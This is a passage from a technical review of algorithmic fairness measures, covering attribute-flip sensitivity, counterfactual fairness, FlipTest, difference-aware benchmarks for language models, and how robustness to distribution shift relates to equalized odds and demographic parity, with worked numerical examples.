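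Maughan and colleagues could have checked this by training the original model twice on the same data and calculating the area under the curve for disagreements between the two versions. If that were also around 70%, the Adult results would be no evidence that sensitivity detects unfairness. They repeated the experiment 30 times because training is random, but they don't report this baseline. The measure did better on synthetic data, where they controlled how gender was related to the outcome, but that test also compared two separately trained models.

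### Does sensitivity partly measure uncertainty?

There is some evidence that prediction sensitivity tracks fairness. In *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak tested Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from a diagram of how features depend on one another, on 14 datasets. For each person, they tried every combination of values for the protected features, kept everything else fixed and recorded the largest change in the predicted probability. Accuracy fell as this sensitivity rose. The pattern was clear on Adult and another census dataset, and weaker on datasets where the networks predicted poorly. On eight datasets the networks had not used the protected features, so the researchers retrained them with a required link between the outcome and every feature.

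Antonucci and colleagues, who treat robust predictions as fair, find this encouraging, but robustness and accuracy may both come from the model's confidence. Suppose changing someone's recorded sex always multiplies their odds of a favourable outcome by 1.65. A score of 0.50 rises to 0.62, but a score of 0.95 only rises to 0.97. The model relies on sex equally in both cases, yet the first person's prediction looks about six times as sensitive. Uncertain predictions are also wrong more often, so sensitivity would correlate with errors even if it contained no information about who is treated unfairly.

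The study doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from confidence. That would require comparing people with the same score but different sensitivities. Antonucci and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational and didn't calculate group metrics.

An analyst could remove the effect of confidence by measuring changes in the odds instead of the probability. But in the example, everyone's odds change by the same factor, so again no prediction would stand out.

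Sensitivity also doesn't show who is disadvantaged. In a bank marketing dataset, Antonucci and colleagues found pairs of people who differed only in whether they were married or single. Both members of a pair had the same sensitivity, although the model predicted the single people's outcomes less well.

### Later comparisons with group metrics

Later researchers have often used attribute flips instead of slopes. Bian (2023), in *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination*, measures the flip rate for protected attributes and calls it "discriminative risk". Bian argues that it covers both individual and group fairness because it averages over the whole dataset, but such an average doesn't compare one group with another. Bian accepts that a score of zero doesn't prove a model is fair, and only claims that a fair model must score zero. Someone who defines fairness as demographic parity would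 reject even that claim, because the offset rule satisfies demographic parity despite its high flip rate.

*FairSHAP* (2025), which Bian wrote with Zhu and You, argues that reducing discriminative risk also controls the demographic parity gap. Some simple arithmetic shows what this would require. The gap between women's and men's acceptance rates is the sum of two parts:

1. the change in women's acceptance rate caused by recording them as women instead of men
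2. the gap that would remain if everyone's record said "man"

For the hair-length rule, the parts are 0 and 64 percentage points, giving a gap of 64. For the offset rule, they are about −49 and 49, which cancel. A low flip rate limits only the first part. *FairSHAP* argues that the features that matter for individual fairness tend to correlate with the protected attribute, so neutralising them should also reduce group differences. This may often work, but it depends on the data, and a low flip rate doesn't guarantee smaller group differences.

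*Measuring Model-Induced Discrimination via Efficient Fairness Approximation* (Bian and Luo, 2024) compared discriminative risk with group metrics and other measures on five datasets. Bian and Luo note that the true level of discrimination in a classifier is unknown, so they looked at how each measure correlates with predictive performance. Those correlations don't show which measure best detects unfairness.

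They also found that measures can disagree sharply about the same model. On German credit data, AdaFair, a method designed to improve fairness, produced no gap in selection rates or true positive rates. Predictive parity and two measures of how unevenly errors affect individuals still indicated bias. A model that accepts everyone would produce the same pattern, though, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily indicate hidden discrimination. *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (2025) avoids relying on any one measure by reporting the flip rate alongside four group metrics.

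The three early studies also didn't test models trained to get a good sensitivity score. Begley and colleagues cite research that altered models so that standard explanation methods gave the protected attribute little importance, while the models' outputs barely changed. A company that knew an auditor would check sensitivity could try the same thing, so even a strong correlation between sensitivity and fairness on ordinary models might disappear once companies had a reason to lower their scores.

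## Changing a recorded attribute and changing a person

Most of the tests so far change one or two entries in a person's record and leave the rest alone. If the person had really belonged to another group, other entries might have been different too. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a formal definition of counterfactual fairness. For a person in group a with other features x, the condition is

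P( Ŷ(a) = y | x, a ) = P( Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a )

for every prediction y and every other group a′. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the model would make if the person had belonged to group a′ and everything that membership causes had changed too. Both sides depend on the person's actual record, because the record is evidence about what this particular person is like.

Checking the condition requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature arises from group membership and from background factors such as talent or temperament. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also tend to like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. With some invented numbers, the equations could be

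Redness of car = aggressiveness + 2 × group

Cost of accidents = $100 × aggressiveness

where group is 0 for Group A and 1 for Group B. Suppose half of all drivers are in each group, and aggressiveness has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in both. To find out what a Group B driver with a car of redness 5 would have paid as a member of Group A, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Infer the background factor. The driver's aggressiveness is 5 − 2 = 3.
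2. Change the driver's group from B to A.
3. Recompute everything that group membership causes. The car's redness is now 3 + 0 = 3.

An attribute flip is only the second step. It leaves the car's redness at 5, and in Group A a car that red would belong to a much more dangerous driver, with an aggressiveness of 5.

If the insurer fits a linear regression to the car's colour alone, the price is $100 + $50 × redness. If the regression also includes the driver's group, the price is $100 × redness − $200 × group. The same driver's prices are:

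| | Colour only | Colour and group |
|---|---|---|
| Actual price | $350 | $300 |
| Price after an attribute flip | $350 | $500 |
| Price if the driver had belonged to Group A | $250 | $300 |
| Passes an attribute-flip test | Yes | No |
| Counterfactually fair | No | Yes |

The attribute flip gives the wrong answer for both rules. The first rule charges Group B for liking red cars, a preference unrelated to accidents. The second removes that effect by subtracting $200, as the offset rule for hiring subtracted 8 from women's hair length. Prediction sensitivity has the same problem, because the price's slope with respect to group is 0 for the first rule and −200 for the second. The two-gradient measure that Maughan and colleagues designed to approximate counterfactual fairness would also give the second rule a positive score, because it adds the sizes of two effects that cancel.

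A counterfactually fair rule can still look unfair to an observer. Under the second rule, a driver in Group B pays $300 and a driver in Group A pays $500 for identical cars of redness 5. The insurer can explain that only a very aggressive member of Group A would choose such a car, but that explanation depends on the causal model being correct. Kusner and colleagues accept that counterfactual assumptions generally cannot be falsified, even with experiments on every variable.

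"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its method on data from 21,790 American law students. The paper assumes that race and sex affect students' earlier grades, LSAT (admissions test) scores and first-year law school grades. One of its models therefore infers each student's underlying "knowledge" and predicts first-year grades from that alone. Its typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex. Some of this lost accuracy may not be a drawback, because the first-year grades could themselves reflect unfair treatment.

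### Matching people across groups

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) avoids the need for a causal model by matching people. To test a hiring model, it pairs each woman with a man so that the total distance between paired people is as small as possible. This kind of pairing, called optimal transport, also defines the earth mover's distance. The *flipset* consists of the women in pairs where the model hires only one person. A woman in the flipset counts as advantaged if the model hires her and as disadvantaged if it hires her counterpart.

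With equal numbers of men and women, some simple counting connects flipsets to demographic parity:

Women hired = pairs with both hired + advantaged women

Men hired = pairs with both hired + disadvantaged women

The model therefore hires equal numbers of men and women exactly when there are as many advantaged women as disadvantaged ones. Black and colleagues prove this for optimal transport, but the same counting argument holds for any one-to-one pairing. The difference between the two numbers therefore gives no information beyond the selection rates, though the pairing does identify people who may have gained or lost.

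That list can reveal problems that selection rates don't show. Black and colleagues tested a hiring model that other researchers had designed to equalise hiring rates, using synthetic data on work experience and hair length. It hired 27% of 10,000 men and 30% of 10,000 women, which looks close to parity. But it advantaged 1,215 women and disadvantaged 715, and the disadvantaged women tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The model had narrowed the gap by rewarding long hair, which hurt everyone with short hair, including experienced women.

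Some of these flips come from errors in the matching, because Black and colleagues used a neural network to approximate the best pairing. When they matched two samples from the same distribution, where there should be almost no flips, they found 315 among 10,000 people. The hiring model produced 1,930 flips, so matching errors are unlikely to explain most of those.

The FlipTest paper also compares its optimal transport method with Kusner and colleagues' causal model on the law school data. The classifier predicted whether students would finish in the top half of their class. Changing black applicants' race with the causal model turned 811 unfavourable predictions into favourable ones, and optimal transport did so for 835. Neither method found changes in the other direction. The applicants that optimal transport flagged tended to have higher grades and test scores than those the causal model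 flagged, so the two methods identified partly different groups of people.

FlipTest still needs a distance between people, which raises the same questions as the similarity metric in individual fairness. It also relies on a hidden assumption about what people would have been like in the other group. In the insurance example, matching by redness pairs the Group B driver whose car is redder than 80% of the group's cars with the Group A driver in the same position. This agrees with the causal model because the model assumes that belonging to Group B makes everyone's car redder by the same amount. Real people might not keep the same place in the ranking if they were in the other group.

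### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

If changing a person's group never changes their prediction (counterfactual fairness), it seems that the groups should get similar predictions overall (demographic parity). *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. Silva (2024), who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

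A counterfactually fair prediction depends on a person's background factors but not on their group. Rosenblatt and Witter prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if those factors are independent of group membership, because the predictions then have the same distribution in every group. In the insurance example, aggressiveness has the same distribution in both groups, so the second rule's prices do too. Silva accepts Rosenblatt and Witter's result for the simplest causal models, so the two papers agree about more than their titles suggest.

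The result can fail if something in the data comes before group membership and correlates with it. Suppose the protected attribute is an applicant's own race. Changing it wouldn't change their mother's race, so a lender who decided by mother's race would satisfy counterfactual fairness, but approval rates would differ greatly between racial groups. Kusner and colleagues respond that mother's race should normally be protected too. Silva stresses that their definition doesn't require this, because someone has to decide which attributes to protect.

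Kusner and colleagues also give a lemma on when demographic parity follows. It has two conditions:

1. The person's record determines every background factor that the predictor uses.
2. Any recorded features that the predictor uses are independent of group, once those background factors are known.

The second insurance rule meets both conditions, because aggressiveness is exactly redness − 2 × group and the price depends only on aggressiveness. Silva admits that this part of the original paper was confusing and mixed two versions of demographic parity, but the first condition matters in practice. Suppose knowledge follows the same bell curve in two groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but a test's random error has a variance of 0.25 in Group A and 1 in Group B. A sensible estimate of a student's knowledge stays closer to the average when the test is less reliable, as it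 is for Group B. If a school admits everyone whose estimated knowledge is above 1, it admits about 13% of Group A and 8% of Group B, although both groups are equally knowledgeable.

The main dispute is whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity and define its output as the background factor. Changing someone's group doesn't change their background factor, so by this definition it doesn't change their prediction either. Rosenblatt and Witter call the construction trivial, and it relies on the analyst being free to choose the causal model.

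Silva objects that a background factor should be a real cause of a person's features, and that calling a model's output a background factor doesn't make it one. Silva's counterexample is a predictor that standardises scores within each group, which is also how one of Rosenblatt and Witter's algorithms achieves parity. In the insurance example, the original equations assume that a driver who likes red more than is usual in Group B would, in Group A, have liked it more than is usual there, to exactly the same degree. No data could confirm this, because nobody has observed a driver in both groups.

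Let ρ be the correlation between how much a driver's taste for red differs from the average in Group B and how much it would have differed in Group A. Suppose both follow bell curves. Under the second rule, a Group B driver with a car of redness 6 pays $400. As a member of Group A, the same driver would have paid:

| ρ | Average price in Group A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $0 |
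| 0.5 | $350 | $87 |
| 0 | $300 | $100 |

All three values of ρ fit the same data, and the rule satisfies demographic parity in every case. It is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. FlipTest assumes this value when it matches drivers by rank.

The theorems don't contradict each other, because Rosenblatt and Witter choose a causal model to suit the predictor, while Silva treats the causal model as a claim about the world. Silva's reading is better for anyone who wants to know whether a model is fair to real people. If analysts can invent the causal model, "counterfactually fair" means no more than "satisfies demographic parity", just as every model is individually fair under its own minimal metric. Rosenblatt and Witter also found that algorithms that, by their account, satisfy both criteria ranked the same law students in very different orders. They ask how this is possible, and a simple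 answer is that demographic parity doesn't restrict which members of a group get the good predictions.

Their first result is still useful to auditors. If nothing in the data influences group membership or shares a cause with it, auditors can use unequal selection rates to refute a claim of counterfactual fairness without building a causal model, but they can't use equal rates to confirm one. Other causal assumptions link robustness to different group criteria, as the next section explains.

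### What would "the same person" be like?

Some scholars think the question behind counterfactual fairness makes no sense for race. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) summarise the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann's argument that race is a social construct bound up with much of a person's life. It may therefore be unreasonable to imagine changing someone's race along with everything associated with it. If someone had grown up as a member of another race, with a different family history, neighbourhood and schools, it isn't clear in what sense they would be the same person.

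Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many more specific changes. Researchers can make some of these changes. For example, randomising the names on job applications changes the race that an employer perceives. Silva adds that even if no single intervention could control every aspect of race, particular aspects could still be causes.

This is a good answer to the claim that race can't cause anything, but it gives "had this person been of another race" several meanings, and a model can be fair under one and unfair under another. The second insurance rule is counterfactually fair if we imagine that the driver had always belonged to Group A and had developed that group's taste in cars. If we change only the insurer's record of the driver's group, the price would have been $500 instead of $300. Someone therefore has to specify which change is meant before a test can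 have a correct answer.

Narrow changes are easier to specify. Garg and colleagues change only the words for identity groups in a text, and they point out that this avoids having to imagine a different person. But narrow changes also miss more. Swapping the name on an application tests whether an employer discriminates by name, and doesn't capture any effect of race on where the applicant went to school.

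Even when people agree on the change, they may disagree about which of its effects are unfair. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women. The gap mostly disappeared within individual departments, because women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) compares several causal definitions of fairness for this case. Basic counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity here, meaning equal admission rates for men and women, so admissions fail it. A *path-dependent* version allows sex to influence admission through the choice of department but in no other way. The data give no good reason to conclude that admissions violated this version, provided that no hidden factor affects both the choice of department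 and admission.

The two versions give opposite results for the same decisions. Which one to use depends on whether women freely preferred the competitive departments or society unfairly steered them there, and on whether the university should correct for such steering.

### When a prediction should depend on group membership

Some medical predictions should change with a patient's sex. Doctors often estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product from muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation, a standard formula for this, uses creatinine level, age and sex. For a creatinine level of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, it gives a kidney function of about 52 for a 60-year-old woman and about 69 for a man of the same age. A result that stays below 60 for three months indicates chronic kidney disease, so changing only the recorded sex could change the diagnosis.

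This dependence on sex is warranted. Men have more muscle on average and produce more creatinine, so the same blood level suggests weaker kidneys in a woman. If the patient had been a man with equally weak kidneys, the creatinine level would probably have been higher, and at about 1.5 the equation would again give 52. An attribute-flip test flags the equation for the same reason it flagged the second insurance rule.

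The 2009 version of the equation also raised the estimate by about 16% for black patients, which could make their kidneys look healthier than they were and delay treatment. Switching this patient's recorded sex in that version would have changed the estimate by about a third, twice as much as switching race. Sex would therefore have had the worse sensitivity score, yet the 2021 version dropped race and kept sex.

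Counterfactual fairness can also be too strict. Women have a far higher risk of breast cancer than men, and being female is part of the cause. A screening model that assigned each woman the risk she would have had as a man could be counterfactually fair with respect to sex, but it would be dangerous to use.

Similar problems arise with text. Garg and colleagues studied a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance, which is clearly a mistake. But "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call pairs like this second one *asymmetric counterfactuals*.

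Swapping one identity word for another changed the classifier's score by an average of 0.14 for short non-toxic comments and 0.24 for short toxic ones. The researchers expected asymmetric pairs, in which the swap should change the score, to be more common among toxic comments. Part of the larger figure could therefore be the classifier correctly recognising insults, but the average doesn't show how much.

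Garg and colleagues then trained a classifier to give both versions of a comment similar scores. The average change in score for toxic comments fell to 0.004, which would be almost perfect if every change were unfair. But the new classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the old one had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals, so the other 56 errors must have a different explanation. The new classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the old one had missed, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals.

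Applying the training only to non-toxic comments didn't solve the problem. The average change for toxic comments still fell to 0.03, because the classifier had learned to treat all the identity words as nearly the same word.

### Measuring warranted and unwarranted differences separately

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models rewarded treating every group the same. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models can also recognise when groups differ. In half of the questions in each set, the correct answer picks out one group. For example, a synagogue hiring a director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. In the other half, the correct answer treats both groups alike. They calculate two scores:

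DiffAware = C / (number of questions where one group is the correct answer)

CtxtAware = C / (C + W)

C is the number of times the model correctly picks out a group, and W is the number of times it picks out a group when it should treat both alike. Four imaginary models show why a single sensitivity score can't replace these:

| Model picks out a group | Share of answers that differentiate | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
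|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0 | undefined |
| Always, and correctly if one is correct | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only when it should | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Only when it shouldn't | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A sensitivity score rates the first model as the fairest and can't distinguish the last two, even though one is always right and the other always wrong. Adjusting the score's threshold or averaging it over more questions wouldn't help, because the score contains no information about which questions are ones where the answers should differ.

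Wang and colleagues found this problem in real models. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored close to perfect on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Prompts that told models to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware scores. Given such a prompt, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was.

Those tests date from late 2024, but a newer model has similar weaknesses. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the same questions with 22 combinations of prompts. On questions about which of two assumptions would be more harmful, its DiffAware score ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, while its CtxtAware score never fell below 0.95. The model often missed real differences, at a rate that depended on the prompts' wording, though it seldom invented one.

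Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, to decide whether the situation justified treating groups differently before answering. This gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, ahead of four other prompting methods. Correcting a model's initial decision didn't always improve its final answer, so recognising a relevant difference is only part of the task.

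All these scores depend on an answer key, and some of the answers are disputed. One set has questions about whether more effort should go into recruiting people from groups underrepresented in an occupation. Someone who opposes affirmative action would disagree with many of the answers marked correct. Wang and colleagues therefore separate questions of fact from questions of value, and advise evaluators to choose the sets that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

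Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, build this judgement into training. They used an automated language-model process to assemble about 2,500 pairs of prompts from four public datasets. The prompts in each pair differ only in race or gender. The researchers worked with domain experts on a policy that labels a pair "invariant" if both prompts should get equivalent responses, "dependent" if the response needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either approach is acceptable. They penalised differences between responses only for the invariant pairs, and the quality of responses to the dependent pairs didn't decline.

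Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are contestable value judgements. Relabelling a pair from "dependent" to "invariant" would make a model's correct response to it count as biased, but would not change the responses or any sensitivity score calculated from them.

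## When robustness to shifted data coincides with group fairness

The tests above change one input at a time, such as a name or a recorded sex. A robust model should also keep performing well when the population changes, and this kind of robustness is much more closely linked to group fairness. Both depend on averages over groups, so a gap between two groups can directly cause a drop in performance when the population changes.

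Suppose a model diagnoses a disease, and it misses 5% of the sick people in Group A and 25% of the sick people in Group B. At one hospital, 80% of the sick patients come from Group A and 20% from Group B, so the model misses

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%

of them. At another hospital, 20% come from Group A and 80% from Group B, and it misses

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21%

The model and its accuracy for each group haven't changed. If it had missed 9% of the sick people in each group, it would have missed 9% at both hospitals. Equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups, so a model that satisfies it keeps the same error rates when the mix of groups changes.

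This link between robustness and fairness holds only if each group's error rate stays the same from one hospital to the next. If patients from Group B come to the other hospital earlier, when the disease is harder to see, the model might miss 40% of them there, even if its error rates were equal across groups at the first hospital.

### From equalized odds to risk invariance

Makar and D'Amour describe what stays fixed using a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Their graph for chest X-rays has arrows from pneumonia and from the patient's sex to the image. Pneumonia and sex can be correlated without either causing the other, for instance because of who goes to a particular hospital. They call this setting "anti-causal" because the model predicts a cause (the disease) from its effect (the image).

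They then consider every dataset that has the same share of sick people and the same causes of the images, but any correlation at all between sex and pneumonia. A model is risk-invariant if its expected loss is the same on all of these datasets. The proof that equalized odds implies risk invariance has three steps:

1. The image depends only on disease and sex, so the images of sick women have the same distribution in every dataset, and the model's average loss on them is always the same. This is also true for sick men, healthy women and healthy men.
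2. The overall loss is a weighted average of those four losses. If w₁ is the share of women among the sick and w₀ is their share among the healthy, then

   Loss = P(sick) × [w₁ × L(sick women) + (1 − w₁) × L(sick men)] + P(healthy) × [w₀ × L(healthy women) + (1 − w₀) × L(healthy men)]

3. Equalized odds makes the two losses inside each pair of brackets equal, so changing w₁ or w₀ has no effect.

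If the model outputs scores, the last step needs a strict version of equalized odds, in which sick women and sick men have the same distribution of scores, and so do healthy women and healthy men. Equal average scores aren't enough. Suppose every sick man gets a score of 0.5, half the sick women get 0.9, and the other half get 0.1. Both averages are 0.5, but the logistic loss for a sick person is −ln(score), which averages 0.69 for the men and 1.20 for the women.

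The proof fails if the features cause the outcome. Makar and D'Amour give the example of predicting heart disease from environmental risk factors. If a new population has different exposure to those factors, the records of sick women may differ too, so the model's loss on them can change.

### Does risk invariance imply equalized odds?

For yes-or-no decisions, robustness to shifted data coincides with group fairness if the loss is the error rate and the share of women among sick people (w₁) and among healthy people (w₀) can change independently. The error rate can stay constant as w₁ changes only if the model misses equal shares of sick women and sick men. Likewise, it can stay constant as w₀ changes only if the model wrongly flags equal shares of healthy women and healthy men as sick.

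For scores, the converse can fail because different distributions of scores can have the same average loss. Suppose every sick man again gets 0.5, while half of the sick women get 0.9 and the other half get about 0.28. The average loss is 0.69 for both sexes, so the mix of sick men and women doesn't affect the overall average. But a doctor who treats everyone with a score above 0.6 would treat half of the sick women and none of the sick men.

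Makar and D'Amour prove a narrower result, that the *best* risk-invariant model satisfies equalized odds. They also assume that some part of the image carries all the information about the disease, isn't affected by sex, and can be separated from the rest. The best risk-invariant model uses only that part, so its scores have the same distribution for sick women as for sick men. The assumption would fail for heart tracings from children and adults, because heart conditions look very different at different ages.

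Demographic parity conflicts with this model whenever pneumonia is more common in one sex. In Makar and D'Amour's deliberately skewed training data, about 79% of the women and 5% of the men had pneumonia. If sick people get an average score of 0.8 and healthy people 0.1, the average is 0.66 for women and 0.13 for men. To equalise them, the model would have to use signs of sex in the image to lower women's scores or raise men's, and its loss would then depend on the mix of sex and pneumonia in the data. Giving everyone the same score would avoid the conflict, but the scores would be useless for diagnosis.

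### The X-ray experiment

Makar and D'Amour tested these results on CheXpert, a public dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept 21,232 studies of patients who either definitely had pneumonia or had no abnormal findings, and held out 30% of them for testing. They left out many of the healthy women to make a training set in which 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of the sick patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. A network could do well on this data by recognising a patient's sex.

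They made six test sets with the same share of sick patients. The share of women among the sick, which was also the share of men among the healthy, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%. At 10%, the correlation between sex and pneumonia was the reverse of the one in training. They compared four versions of the same network:

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | Best on the training mix, but performance fell quickly on other mixes |
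| Penalty for violating demographic parity | Learned to use sex in the opposite direction |
| Penalty for violating equalized odds | Still used sex, though less than the network with no penalty |
| Penalty from robustness research | Most robust, and closest to equalized odds |

The robustness method reweights the data so that sex and pneumonia are uncorrelated, then penalises differences between the sexes. It outperformed the penalty designed for equalized odds, probably because of small samples. The equalized odds penalty compares sick women with sick men in each training batch of 64 images, but an average batch contains about 19 sick patients, only two of them men. Reweighting avoids splitting the batch this way, but it counts each sick man 6.6 times, so it could also become unstable if the data were even more skewed. The network trained with reweighting was more robust, but it did worse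 than the unpenalised network on the training mix, where sex helps predict pneumonia.

Across the four networks, robustness coincided with equalized odds but not with demographic parity. The network with the demographic parity penalty had a smaller parity gap than the most robust network, but its loss varied more between test sets. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), which also uses CheXpert, similarly warns that removing demographic information can create new bias.

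However, Makar and D'Amour made every test set by resampling images from the same source, which guarantees that sick women look the same in every set. The experiment shows that the training methods can work when the assumptions hold, but real hospitals may also differ in their equipment or in how ill their patients are.

The six test sets could also miss some unfair models, because w₁ and w₀ always changed together. Suppose a model misses 24% of sick women and 10% of sick men, and wrongly diagnoses 16% of healthy women and 10% of healthy men. With 30% of patients sick, its overall error rate would be 14.2% on all six test sets, even though it is worse for women among both the sick and the healthy. As the share of women rises among the sick, it falls among the healthy, and the drop in false alarms exactly offsets the rise in missed cases. A tester could expose such a model by changing one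 share at a time.

An auditor who tests robustness this way needs each patient's sex and true diagnosis to build the test sets, and could use the same data to calculate equalized odds directly.

### Different shifts match different criteria

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, get an exact equivalence by tracking how often a model says yes instead of its loss. Let π be the share of applicants who come from Group B. If nothing changes within either group, then

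Overall selection rate = rate for A + π × (rate for B − rate for A)

This is a straight line whose slope is the demographic parity gap, so the selection rate stays constant exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity. The hiring model from the start of this report selected 56% of Group A and 38% of Group B. It would select 52.4% of a pool that is 80% Group A and 41.6% of a pool that is 20% Group A.

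If the mix changes only among qualified applicants, the same model still accepts 80% of them, because its true positive rate is 80% in both groups. Taturyan and colleagues prove that a model satisfies equalized odds exactly when its true and false positive rates stay constant under changes like this. The hiring model is therefore stable under one kind of shift but not another, and a robustness test matches a particular fairness criterion only if the tester picks the right shift.

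Base rates can also change within a group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that a model that satisfied equalized odds before such a change still does afterwards, provided that the distribution of features stays the same among qualified people in each group and among unqualified people in each group. If the share of Group B who are qualified rose from 30% to 50%, the hiring model's true and false positive rates would stay at 80% and 20%. But its selection rate for Group B would rise from 38% to 50%, and the share of accepted people in Group B who are qualified would rise from 63% to 80%. The same model would therefore score much better on demographic parity and predictive parity.

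These equivalences are facts about weighted averages, so they add nothing for an auditor who already knows the rates for each group. They could help an auditor who knows only the overall rate and the mix of groups in each place. In the hospital example, the share of missed cases rose by 12 percentage points when Group B's share rose by 60 points. If the hospitals differ only in their mix of groups, the gap between the groups must be 12 / 0.6 = 20 points.

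Taturyan and colleagues' own results show why this assumption is risky. They trained models on income data from California and tested them in 11 other states with different racial mixes. Their method, which trains a model to keep its selection rate close to a target whatever the mix, stayed closer to the target than the other fairness methods, partly because the others don't train towards that target. Its selection rate still varied somewhat with the share of White residents. Taturyan and colleagues say this is because the states don't differ in exactly the way their theory assumes. An auditor who read the slope across states as the gap between groups could be wrong for the same reason.

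### Three causes of bias and three group criteria

Anthis and Veitch connect robustness to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. They build on *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which showed that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity under some causal graphs and equalized odds under others.

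Anthis and Veitch's Theorem 1 compares biased training data with an unbiased target population. Take all the counterfactually fair models and choose the one with the lowest expected loss on the training data. According to the theorem, no other model, fair or unfair, has a lower expected loss on the target population, if the link between group and outcome in the training data comes entirely from one of two sources:

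- **Selection on predictors:** people's features and group affect whether they appear in the data.
- **Selection on the label:** people's outcome and group affect whether they appear in the data. In this case, the overall share of positive outcomes must also be the same in the training data and the target population.

This is because group membership, and the features it affects, contain no extra information about the outcome in the target population, so the best model there ignores them. The relationship between the remaining features and the outcome is the same in both populations, so a fair model can learn it from the biased data. Fairness then doesn't reduce accuracy, as long as accuracy is measured in the target population. The theorem doesn't cover measurement error, because a model trained on wrong labels learns to predict those labels instead of the true outcome.

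Anthis and Veitch also match each source of bias with a group criterion:

| Source of bias | Example | Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects which crimes the police report and prosecute, but not who commits them | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Disease and social class affect who has lab tests, and the data include only people who had them | Equalized odds |
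| Selection on predictors | Financial records and group affect who becomes a bank's customer, and the data include only customers | Calibration across groups |

An example with selection on the label shows why the source of bias matters. Suppose 20% of people in each group have a disease, and a model flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in both groups. A clinic's records include 80% of the sick people in each group, but 40% of the healthy people in Group A and only 10% of those in Group B. Starting with 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

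| | Everyone, A and B | Clinic records, A | Clinic records, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 each | 480 | 240 |
| Share who are sick | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| Share flagged | 24% | 33% | 57% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those flagged who are sick | 67% | 80% | 94% |

The model treats the groups identically and satisfies all three criteria for the whole population. In the clinic's records, it fails demographic parity and calibration only because of which people are missing from them. Equalized odds still holds because it compares the groups separately among sick people and among healthy people. If a developer changed the model to satisfy demographic parity on these records, it would treat the groups differently in the wider population.

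The correspondence with calibration needs more care than Anthis and Veitch give it. It holds for a score that keeps all the information the fair features contain about the outcome, but a yes-or-no decision usually discards some of it. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a medium or high income, and 75% of people with medium incomes and 95% of people with high incomes repay, whatever their group. If 80% of the approved customers in Group A have high incomes, compared with 20% in Group B, then 91% of the approved customers in Group A will repay, compared with 79% in Group B. Because these rates differ, the approvals fail calibration even though the rule ignores group membership.

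### The assumptions and the Adult test

Besides knowing the causal graph, Anthis and Veitch need three assumptions:

- **A purely spurious association:** once a person's group is known, only the features that group membership doesn't affect contain information about the outcome.
- **Faithfulness:** variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it, so no two effects happen to cancel exactly.
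- **No confounding of the protected attribute:** nothing causes both a person's group and their features or outcome.

The assumption of a purely spurious association rules out many familiar kinds of disadvantage. If discrimination gives one group worse schooling, and schooling affects people's records and their job performance, then group membership affects a feature that also helps predict job performance. Anthis and Veitch name such cases as a subject for future work.

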